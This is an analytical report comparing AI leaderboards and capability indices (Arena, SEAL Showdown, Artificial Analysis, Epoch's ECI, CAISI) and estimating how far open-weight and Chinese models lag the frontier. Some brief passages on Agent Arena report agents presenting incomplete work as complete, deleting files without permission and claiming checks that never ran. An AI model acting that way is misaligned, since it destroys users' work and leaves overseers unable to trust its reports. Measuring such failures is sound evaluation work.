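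LMArena also sorts prompts into 23 occupational fields and publishes leaderboards for the eight largest. In November 2025, Anthropic's Claude models led in software and mathematics, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led in writing and science, and OpenAI's models scored highly in medicine. A company can therefore be at the frontier on medical questions but well behind on programming questions.

Gostev's test of nonsense questions reveals a weakness that votes on ordinary prompts may miss. He gave models about 155 of these questions, such as how much of a company's software release rate to attribute to its indentation style. An AI judge graded whether each model objected. The newest Claude models did best, while the GPT and Gemini models he tested went along with the nonsense about half the time. Yet in March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another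 on Arena's text leaderboard.

### Checking facts and watching agents work

In July 2026 Arena added a measure of factuality to its text and search boards. Arena samples battles and uses AI to extract every claim that someone could check on the web from the answers. Search agents then estimate the chance that each claim is true, and the answer with the higher average wins the factual comparison. By launch Arena had checked more than 2 million claims. In the text battles, 87% were true.

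An answer with no checkable claims isn't punished for silence. It ties with an answer whose claims are mostly true and beats one whose claims are mostly false. To stop models from climbing by saying nothing, Arena combines the factual results with users' votes. It looks for the scores that make the following total as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = (1 - w)\,L_{\text{votes}}(\theta) + w\,L_{\text{facts}}(\theta)$$

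Each L measures how badly a set of scores fits one kind of result. Arena sets w, the weight on facts, at 25%. The factual adjustment is off unless a reader turns it on.

Factuality and popularity were only weakly related. As the weight on facts rose, the scores of OpenAI's and xAI's models rose or held steady, while those of Anthropic's and Google's fell or held steady. The scores of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 fell sharply. This matters for the November text count, which consisted of Google, Meta and Anthropic and left out OpenAI. Meta entered that count with a later model, Muse Wonder, which the July results don't cover and which may not share Muse Spark 1.1's weakness.

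Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) calls the checking behind this measure "very pedantic" and notes that a helpful answer that is 90% true can be worth more than a short one that is entirely true. The 25% weight is a judgment about how much accuracy matters, and a different weight could put different companies within the cut-off.

Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, relies even less on votes. Arena gives each session one randomly chosen model and records what happens while it works, instead of asking users to compare two answers. A model's score is the difference between its results and the average across models. Because the assignment is random, a model can get easier tasks only by chance.

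The board began with five signals:

- whether the user marks the task as a success
- whether praise outnumbers complaints
- whether the model carries out corrections
- how quickly it recovers from a failed command
- whether it tries to use tools that don't exist

The last two signals don't depend on the user's opinion, which makes them harder to score well on by charming users. But good signals are difficult to design. Until October, Arena's recovery signal covered only sessions in which something had gone wrong, so a model that never made a mistake got no credit for it. Arena also found that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete, which it calls "bluffing", and a user who doesn't notice may approve it.

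OpenAI does better on this board than on the text board. On 13 August, Arena gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 a net improvement of 12.19% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 10.86%, based on almost 1.8 million sessions. In October, Arena added an Alignment Index, which covers failures such as deleting files without permission or claiming to have run checks that never happened. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were among the highest-scoring of the 27 models compared. Of those three companies, only Anthropic was within 25 points of the top on the text board that month.

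### A different group of voters

SEAL Showdown, run by the data company Scale AI, also ranks models by human preference but draws on different people. According to the *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), verified users chat with a model of their choice, and the site occasionally asks them to compare that model's next answer with another model's. Each person may have only one account. The users' median age is 31, 89% have a college degree, and most of their questions need no more than a high school or undergraduate education.

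These voters like long answers too. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Voters also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because a delay suggests careful thought. Scale AI adjusts for length, formatting and loading time, which moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth, behind models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Adjusting for length alone also moved it to fourth.

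The counts in the table come from applying the 25-point rule to the published scores of three preference rankings from autumn 2025. LMArena's balanced ranking gives equal weight to the eight largest occupational fields.

| Ranking | Leader | Developers within 25 points |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL Showdown, 20 September | OpenAI | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| LMArena, balanced by occupation, November | Google | Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba |
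| LMArena, expert prompts, November | Anthropic | Anthropic |

Anthropic is the only company in all three rows. SEAL Showdown ranked models from only four companies, so Alibaba could not have qualified there. On the expert board, Google was 36 points behind, with an uncertainty of about 29 points, so it might have been within the cut-off. But Google's position differs too much between the first two rankings for chance to explain. It led LMArena's balanced ranking and was 53 points behind OpenAI on SEAL Showdown, although both boards adjust for style.

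In a later table from Scale AI, which includes models released in December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash are tied for first, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. These three companies were also at the frontier in March 2026 by Arena's text scores, along with xAI, which has no model in Scale's table.

A leaderboard's order depends partly on who votes. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 108,000 SEAL Showdown prompts and found that voters' professions affected which models they preferred, even after accounting for topic and style. On 32,535 coding comparisons, software engineers rated all four of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models higher than other users did. A leaderboard with more engineers among its voters would tend to put Anthropic further ahead in coding.

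## What scored tests and composite indices show

A scored test gives every model the same tasks, and an answer key, a program or a grader decides whether it succeeded, so the result doesn't depend on who votes. A composite index combines the results of several tests into one number, so somebody has to choose the tests and their weights. In November 2026 a closely watched index had Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the first three places, while Arena's text board had Google, Meta and Anthropic within 25 points of the top.

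### How the Artificial Analysis index is built

The Intelligence Index comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Version 5.0.1 has nine tests in four equally weighted categories.

| Category | Test | What the model does | Weight | Private tasks or answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long office projects with many source files | 15% | Yes |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across several business apps | 5% | Yes |
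| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% | No |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real open-source software | 15% | Yes |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 10% | No |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific work on a command line | 15% | No |
| Science | CritPt | Research-level physics problems | 10% | Yes |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions | 15% | Yes |
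| General | HLE-Diamond | Very hard questions from many academic fields | 10% | No |

The index is the average of the test scores s, weighted by w:

$$I = \sum_{k=1}^{9} w_k s_k$$

A gain of 10 percentage points on FrontierCode raises a model's score on the index by 1.5 points, while the same gain on GDP.pdf raises it by 0.5 points. The tests are mainly text-based and in English. Artificial Analysis tests speech, other languages and visual reasoning separately, so a company that leads in those areas gets almost no credit for it in the index.

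The scoring rules also favor some kinds of model. On AutomationBench, a model that breaks something it should have left alone scores zero on that task. A third of AA-Omniscience's weight depends on not giving false answers, which rewards models that decline to answer instead of guessing.

AA-Briefcase produces a rating rather than a percentage. AI judges grade the work against checklists and compare pairs of submissions, and a formula like Arena's turns the results into the rating. To fit the rating into its index, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so a 100-point lead in the rating becomes a lead of only 0.75 points in the index. The judges are models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Using three companies' models reduces the risk that a judge favors models from its own developer, but Meta and the Chinese developers have no model on the panel.

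#### Effort settings

Many models have an effort setting that controls how long they reason before answering. When version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index appeared, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its maximum setting. According to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, its lowest setting scored 23 points less and cut the average cost per task from $10.04 to $0.98. The resulting score of 35 is one point below that of Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

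A ranking by each model's best score therefore measures something different from a ranking at a fixed price. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra cost $0.96 per task and was still among the ten highest-scoring models. Higher effort settings don't always raise scores. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports a programming test by another company, Vals.ai, on which Opus 5 scored 89.8% at "high" and slightly less at the two settings above it.

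#### How precise the index is

The index uses only 40 CritPt problems and 66 Terminal-Bench tasks, and repeating them doesn't make up for having so few. If each test's tasks are a random sample of those it could have contained, the choice of tasks could move a model's index score by up to about 3 points either way. Comparisons between models are more reliable than this rough estimate suggests because all the models take the same tasks, but a lead of one or two points is still weak evidence that one company is ahead.

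### The November order beside Arena's

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead in October from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which had 58 points. Claude Fable 5.2 passed Carbon to take first place in November with 65 points, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then entered in second place, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, a small improvement on Carbon, came third. Both must therefore have scored between 58 and 65.

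Meta was much further back. Artificial Analysis's *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gives Muse Wonder 44 points, 21 behind the leader. The score is for the standard version, not the more capable Muse Wonder Full.

| Developer | Artificial Analysis index | Arena text board, 23–29 November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st, Claude Fable 5.2 (65) | 5th, Claude Opus 5.5; Fable 5.2 is 8th |
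| OpenAI | 2nd, GPT-6.2 Astra | No model in the top ten |
| Google | 3rd, Gemini 4 Neon | 1st, Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Meta | Muse Wonder (44) | 4th, Muse Wonder |

If we count developers within 10 points of the top of the index, the frontier consists of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Arena's 25-point rule also gives three developers, but with Meta instead of OpenAI.

Neither GPT-6.2 Astra nor its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was in Arena's top ten. GPT-6.2 Astra was only about a week old, which might explain its absence, but GPT-6 Astra had been on Arena since September. Arena and the Artificial Analysis index had already differed in July. On 7 July OpenAI's best model was tenth on Arena's text board, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*. Ten days later OpenAI was one point from the top of the Artificial Analysis index, partly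 because of a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The most likely reason is that the two measures cover different work. The index gives most of its weight to long projects, programming and research problems, while Arena's text board covers whatever people ask a chatbot. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds Fable 5.2 no better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes and recommends Fable for difficult, complex or long tasks. This is consistent with Fable's eighth place on Arena. Arena's web development board is closer to the index, with Anthropic first and Google and OpenAI next.

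The index is better evidence than the text board of which companies can automate difficult work, but worse evidence of which chatbot people will enjoy using. Meta's low index score therefore doesn't contradict its high rank among voters.

### Saturated tests and new versions

A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. Their scores are then close together even if one model is much better than another at harder work. If two models score 96% and 98%, the gap is two percentage points, but the first makes twice as many mistakes. A count of companies "within five points" on such a test would include almost all of them.

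Artificial Analysis replaces tests that the leading models have largely mastered. Version 4.0 of its index dropped three such tests in January 2026, and the top score fell from 73 to about 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. In September, Artificial Analysis retired GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, for the same reason. Scores from different versions aren't comparable, so a developer's score can fall by 20 points while its model stays the same.

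Changes to an index affect any count of labs above a fixed score. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) announced that six labs had a model above 50, up from two in early June. But Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) had already listed models above 50 from six developers in April. A new version of the index, released between the two announcements on 16 June, upgraded three tests, removed one and changed the weights. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 60 in April but can't have scored more than 56 on the new version. The number of labs above 50 did rise from two to six on the new version, but that score had become harder to reach since April.

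A cut-off measured from the leader avoids part of this problem. The next table uses a cut-off of nine points because Artificial Analysis described the July newcomers as within "single digits" of first place. The lists for January, April and November are minimums.

| Date in 2026 | Version | Top score | Developers within 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4.0 | 51 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Z.ai |
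| 30 April | 4.0 | 60 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Moonshot, Xiaomi, DeepSeek |
| 17 July | 4.1 | 60 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, xAI, Z.ai, Meta |
| Late November | 5 | 65 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |

The January scores come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, and the other counts follow from the scores and ranks above. The April and July lists each include six developers, but only three are in both.

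Google's position changed the most. It was three points from the top in April, missed the nine-point cut-off in July, and still ranked no higher than tenth in early September. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) described industry insiders asking whether Google could still catch up. Eight weeks later it was first. The delay of one flagship model had made it look much weaker than it turned out to be.

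### Why the open-weight gap grew in October

Version 5, released on 27 October, widened the apparent gap between open and closed models. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3 and 12 points behind on version 5, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46.

The 12-point gap depends on what counts as open. Artificial Analysis counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as open although Moonshot hadn't yet released its weights, which it had promised by 4 November. The best models that people could already download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, both scored 32, which made the gap 26 points.

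ITHome attributes the change to private tests. Developers can raise a model's scores on public questions by training it on those questions, or on very similar material, without making it better at anything else. Artificial Analysis announced that version 5 of its index was the first to consist mostly of private data sets, and ITHome puts their share, including hidden answers, at 60%. If open models had relied more on public questions than closed models had, removing those questions would widen the gap.

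This explanation is plausible, but it can't easily account for the whole change. The private share was already 45% in version 4.3, according to an announcement that the newsletter The Code reproduced. Suppose the tests had stayed the same and only this share had changed. If p is the open model's deficit on private tests and q its deficit on public ones, then

$$0.45p + 0.55q = 3, \qquad 0.60p + 0.40q = 12$$

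The solution, p = 36 and q = −24, would require the open model to trail by 36 points on private tests while leading by 24 on public ones. That is hard to believe, so most of the change must have come from new tests and new weights within each group.

The largest gaps that ITHome reports are also on public tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, against 68% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, against 63% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Given the tests' weights, HLE-Diamond accounts for about 3 of the 12 index points between Kimi and Opus, and Terminal-Bench-Science for up to 4 more. On FrontierCode, which is private, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%, against 25.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If the main difference between private and public tests were that open models had practiced on the public ones, we would expect open models to compare worse with closed models on private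 tests.

There is better evidence that the new tests are harder and reward different skills. In April, when the overall gap was 6 points, the best three open models scored 4% to 12% on CritPt, against 27% for GPT-5.5. They also trailed GPT-5.5 by at least 15 percentage points on the harder command-line tasks. Part of the difference had not shown up on easier tests, and version 5 gave more weight to difficult work with tools.

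Version 5 also widened the gaps between scores more generally. The gap between the lowest and highest effort settings grew from 20 points to 29 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and from 10 to 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Tuning to public tests can't explain this, because each comparison involves a single model. If the gap between open and closed models had grown by the same proportion, 3 points would have become 4 to 6. The remaining 6 to 8 points would then come from the particular skills that version 5 tests, from lost advantages on public questions, or from both.

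The comparison is harder to interpret because developers have had little time to prepare for a new test, even if its questions are public. A better check would compare each model's results on public and private tasks of the same kind. AutomationBench would suit this well, because Artificial Analysis uses a held-out portion of it. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the jump from 3 to 12 is good evidence that open models were further behind on demanding work than the old index indicated, but weak evidence that their developers had gamed that index.

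### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Replacing tests makes it hard to follow progress over several years. A model from 2023 was never run on the tests of 2026 and would score zero on most of them. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by estimating the difficulty of each test along with the capability of each model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) describes the method, which resembles the item response theory used to design school and intelligence tests.

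The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that determines how sharply the benchmark separates models near its level. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. This is the same S-shaped curve that Arena uses for battles, with the benchmark in place of an opponent. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores together.

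Two models can be compared even if they haven't taken the same test. In an invented example, an old test and a new test both have a slope of 1. The first model scores 50% on the old test and the second scores 88%, which puts the second model 2 units above the first. The second model also scores 27% on the new test, so that test's difficulty is 1 unit above the model. A third model takes only the new test and scores 73%, which puts it 1 unit above the test's difficulty and therefore 4 units above the first model. Real slopes are unknown, so the method needs many such links between tests.

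As on Arena, the zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to Globaia, a site that charts the index. Epoch refits the whole index when it adds models or tests, so older scores can shift by a few points. Globaia used the Artificial Analysis index until November 2026 but stopped because version 5 rescored only the newest models. Artificial Analysis now has its own Progress Index, which also uses item response theory to compare models released years apart.

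In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led the ECI, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 161 and Claude Opus 5 at 159. At about the same time, the Artificial Analysis index ranked Opus 5 first at 61, followed by Fable 5 at 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59. The two indices put different companies first, but both companies were very close to the top on each, and neither lead means much. For comparison, Google's earlier Gemini 3 Pro has an ECI of 154, with a range of about 152 to 158, in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

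On the ECI, open models have trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This makes it less likely that open models were almost level with closed ones before version 5 of the other index appeared.

A single capability score can't show that a model is strong in one area and weak in another. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* scores models on four skill axes instead of one, partly because tests that are trivial for people can be hard for AI, which no single order of difficulty can capture. It also cites Epoch's work suggesting that models differ in more than general capability. With four scores per model, there may be four leaders, and the number of frontier developers would depend on how an analyst combined the scores.

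### Leads that differ by task

Anthropic published Fable 5.2's results on several separate tests when it released the model. The first four rows of the table come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, and the last comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Developers within 10 percentage points of the top |
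|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 69.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% | 3 |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4% | 41.4% | 53.9% | 2 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 74.6% | 68.1% | 64.8% | 3 |
| RoboDojo (controlling a simulated robot) | 64.9% | 29.8% | – | 1 |
| Remote Labor Index (freelance projects) | 41.3% | about 21% | – | 1 |

OpenAI's results are for GPT-6 Astra, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out a few days later. The science result is for Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable, but outside organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research must apply to use it. Anthropic chose which tests to publish, so the table may overstate its lead. Even so, the number of developers near the top ranges from one to three depending on the task, and Google leads on business workflows.

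Among tests of economically useful work, the Remote Labor Index shows the most striking difference between models. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and scores them by the share of projects on which their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Fable 5.2 completed almost twice as many projects successfully as the next-best models in Anthropic's table, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5.

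On the Artificial Analysis index, three companies were within 7 points of one another that month. Both results can be accurate. A long project fails if any important part fails, so a small advantage at each step can become a large one over the whole project. Suppose a project has 20 steps. A model that gets each step right 96% of the time finishes 44% of projects without a mistake, while one at 93% finishes only 23%. The gap is 3 percentage points per step but 21 per project, so a rule that counts developers within 10 points of the leader would include both when scoring steps but only one when scoring projects.

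### Whether the size of a gap means anything

Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that this problem affects every measure of AI. Measuring how far one model is ahead of another requires a scale on which each point represents the same amount of capability, just as each degree Celsius represents the same difference in temperature. Lewis argues that no such scale exists. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who scores 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better.

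In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka (2026) had made a similar point about plotting scores over time. Most tests mix different tasks and have no natural unit, so a trend's calculated slope or turning points may reflect the choice of tasks more than anything about AI.

Lewis separates two steps in any measurement. The score has to reflect what the test measures, and what the test measures has to reflect what we care about. The order of two models can be preserved even if both relationships are loose, but the size of the gap between them is preserved only if both are almost exact. Arena scores do well on the first step, because a 50-point lead always means the same odds of winning a vote. But twice the odds of winning doesn't mean twice the capability, so the size of a lead doesn't show how much more capable a model is.

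The ECI's equal units come from the S-shaped curve in its formula. On that curve, going from 96% to 98% on a test takes about nine times as much added capability as going from 50% to 52%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which makes the two improvements equal. Lewis points out that the straight line fitted the data about as well as the curve, explaining 86.8% of the variation compared with 86.4%. We therefore can't determine from the data which units are right.

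Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem, because other curves hardly change the broad picture. The more serious problem is that the method assumes the same shape of curve for every test, from chess puzzles to software projects. Without that assumption, the method can only rank the models. Test developers also design tests to separate the models available at the time. If newer tests separate models more sharply in ways the formula doesn't fully correct for, the same real difference will look larger now than it did in 2023.

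This could affect one of Epoch's main findings, that the best ECI score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Lewis notes that many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as reasoning models, and that tests released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier tests. The speed-up might therefore partly reflect a change in the tests. Lewis admits this evidence is far from conclusive, since steeper slopes are also compatible with the ECI being right.

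Time horizons show how much the choice of scale can matter. A model's time horizon, as estimated by the research organization METR, is how long a human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. The gain was 426 minutes, which is more than Opus 4.5's entire time horizon, or about 1.3 doublings. Lewis estimates that each doubling corresponds to roughly 6 percentage points on METR's tasks, which makes the same gain about 8 points. If rival companies had made these models, an analyst could use the same evidence to describe the maker of Opus 4.5 as far behind or fairly close.

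#### Replies to the argument

One reader of the LessWrong version, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, objected that the ECI and METR's time horizons have a correlation of 0.85, so different tests seem to measure something in common. Lewis agreed that this supports a general sense of "more capable", but said it is better evidence for the order of models than for the distances between them.

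Another reader argued that taking the logarithm of time horizons solves the problem by turning the exponential into a straight line. Lewis answered that a logarithm makes the graph easier to read but doesn't show whether capability grows with the time horizon or with its logarithm. Others suggested treating capability as several dimensions, or asked whether the exact shape of a curve matters when nearly every measure is improving. That last reply is enough for the claim that AI is getting better, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a company is close to the leader.

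Lewis's argument weakens comparisons between dates more than it weakens a count on a single date. A cut-off divides an ordered list, and stretching the scale doesn't change the order. In November, any cut-off between 46 and 58 on the Artificial Analysis index would have separated Google from Moonshot and Meta. Only a very uneven scale would make Meta closer to the leader than Google was. The July list is harder to divide, because xAI had 54 points and Z.ai and Meta had 51, and no fact about capability makes a cut-off between them the right one.

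To conclude that the frontier is converging because a 97-point gap shrank to 22 points a year later, in 2026, we have to assume that a point meant the same at both score levels. That is true of votes on Arena, so voters did find the leading models harder to tell apart. But the web development and freelance results suggest that the companies' underlying capabilities may not have drawn closer.

Lewis advises asking about specific consequences and measuring those. For AI in general, Lewis considers economic indicators the least bad summary, because people already know why a doubling of unemployment would matter, but not why an ECI of 300 would. But these indicators are slower and depend on much besides capability, including prices, habits and how quickly companies build products around a model.

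## How many months behind the others are

Analysts often describe a near-frontier developer as some number of months behind the leader. Lags in months are easier to compare across tests than gaps in points, because a month is the same length on every test. They also give a rough idea of how long a capability stays exclusive to the company that reached it first. Most published lags for the best Chinese and open-weight models of 2026 are between three and eight months. But one model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was less than two months behind on one index and about five on another.

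### Two ways to compute a lag

The first method compares dates. If a follower releases a model on date D with score S, and T is the earliest date on which a leading model scored at least S, then

$$\text{lag} = D - T$$

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied this rule to the Artificial Analysis index. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, and the first closed model to reach that score, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, was 3.4 months older. The method needs only the order of the scores, so it works even if, as Lewis argues, the points on an index don't represent equal amounts of capability.

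Leading models come out weeks or months apart, so a follower's score usually falls between two of them. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which estimates capability from many tests, Kimi K3 fell between two OpenAI models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) therefore gives a range for how far behind Kimi K3 was, 4.4 to 5.3 months, with one figure for each OpenAI model.

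The result also depends on the date of the count, because a follower that releases nothing falls another month behind every month. In late November 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had 1,488 points on Arena's text board, while Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February, had 1,503. Kimi K3 was therefore at least five months behind when it came out on 16 July, and almost ten months behind by the end of November. The newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 5 points less than Kimi K3, so it didn't narrow the gap.

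The second method divides the gap in points by the leader's rate of progress, r:

$$\text{lag} = \frac{S_{\text{leader}} - S_{\text{follower}}}{r}$$

This method doesn't require a record of when the leader passed each score, but it assumes that the leader improves at a steady pace and that a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale.

### Moonshot's 13 months on Arena

The top score on Arena's text board rose from 1,503 in March to 1,527 in November, or about 3 points a month. Moonshot was 39 points behind the leader, or 13 months at that rate. Even with that gap, its answers would win about 44 votes in 100 against the leader's.

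The figure is fragile because the top score rose slowly and in jumps. It gained only 4 points, about 0.7 a month, between March and early September. Moonshot was then 18 points behind, so the same calculation would have given a lag of more than two years. A month later, Google's Gemini 4 Argon raised the top score to 1,525, which doubled Moonshot's gap to 37 points but halved its calculated lag to about a year.

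The leader's score affects both the gap and the rate of progress, so a lower score for the leader can also make the lag longer. ITHome lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,527 plus or minus 10. If its true score is 1,517, Moonshot's gap shrinks to 29 points, but the rate of progress falls proportionally more, and the lag grows to almost 17 months. If the true score is 1,537, the lag is less than 12 months.

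Moonshot still scores less than the leader did in March, so the calculation also requires assuming that the top score was rising just as slowly before March. Since early 2023, the top score has risen about 205 points, or 4 to 5 points a month. At that rate, Moonshot is eight or nine months behind.

Arena's voters and models also changed during 2026. Claude Opus 4.6's score stayed the same, which suggests that the scale held steady, but the score is based on votes from the whole period, so it would change slowly even if the scale drifted.

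The lag is much shorter in web development. The top score there rose about 29 points a month between January and late November, so Alibaba's 70-point gap amounts to less than two and a half months. The dates roughly agree, since the top score passed Alibaba's 1,752 points sometime between mid-June and early October. Alibaba's gap in points was almost twice Moonshot's, so the 13 months mostly reflect how slowly votes on everyday chat register progress.

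### Lags from scored tests

#### Epoch AI

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the leading model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three months in its earlier estimate for January 2023 to October 2025.

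To decide what counted as significantly better, Epoch resampled the test results many times and refitted the index each time. It treated an open model as level with a leading one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This rule favors followers, especially those with few test results, because a very uncertain score is hard to distinguish from a higher one. When Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the leading model's, the average lag rose to six months.

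The second method gives an even longer lag. Open models were 8 ECI points behind on average, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. The top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress, and the interval is six to nine months. The same index can therefore give a lag of four, six or seven months for the same group of models.

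Epoch AI found that Chinese models have lagged behind the frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. This group overlaps with open-weight models, but it includes closed Chinese models and excludes open American ones such as Meta's Llama.

#### CAISI and the UK institute

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier when it came out in April. Its closest match in CAISI's results was GPT-5, from August 2025. CAISI's method resembles the ECI but scores individual tasks instead of whole tests and doesn't fit a separate slope to each. As on Arena, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 plus or minus 28, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance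 of solving, the odds of success were about 3 to 1 for Opus 4.6 and 14 to 1 for GPT-5.5.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported a shorter lag. Overall, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In cybersecurity it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only cybersecurity. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, and ten at a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. The best open models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

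#### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, would be a suitable measure of how far behind developers are if it covered more of them. According to the forum user louismegatron, METR's current data set had no Chinese model in spring 2026, though the previous one did. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may measure a model late or skip it, so a developer's absence doesn't necessarily mean that its models are weak.

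The measure also shows how much the two methods can differ. Scaling01 estimates that time horizons for software tasks double about every four months. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was about 1.3 doublings longer than that of Opus 4.5. If a rival's best model had matched Opus 4.5 on the day Opus 4.6 appeared, the rival would have been five months behind by the trend but ten weeks behind by the calendar, because Anthropic released the two models ten weeks apart.

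### Why the estimates disagree

GLM-5.2 is a useful test case because several groups measured it within weeks of its release on 16 June. Each lag in the table starts at the release date of the model that GLM-5.2 matched.

| Measure | Model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim, coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 0.6–2 |
| Artificial Analysis index 4.1 | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
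| CAISI, cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4.3 |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 |
| UK AISI, simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7 |

DeepSeek's own figures for V4 Pro give the shortest lag, showing it level with American models that were only two months old. On the mathematics tests in CAISI's suite, V4 Pro scored 96% to 97% and almost matched the leaders. But on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, it scored 44%, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5. It was also far behind on a partly private test of abstract reasoning.

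Private questions explain only part of the difference. V4 Pro did just as badly on a set of hacking challenges that CAISI describes as public but that DeepSeek's report didn't feature, scoring 32% against GPT-5.5's 71%. CAISI's estimate is more trustworthy than DeepSeek's because CAISI committed to its tests before it saw any results, while DeepSeek chose which results to publish. CAISI's choice of tests still affects its estimate, though.

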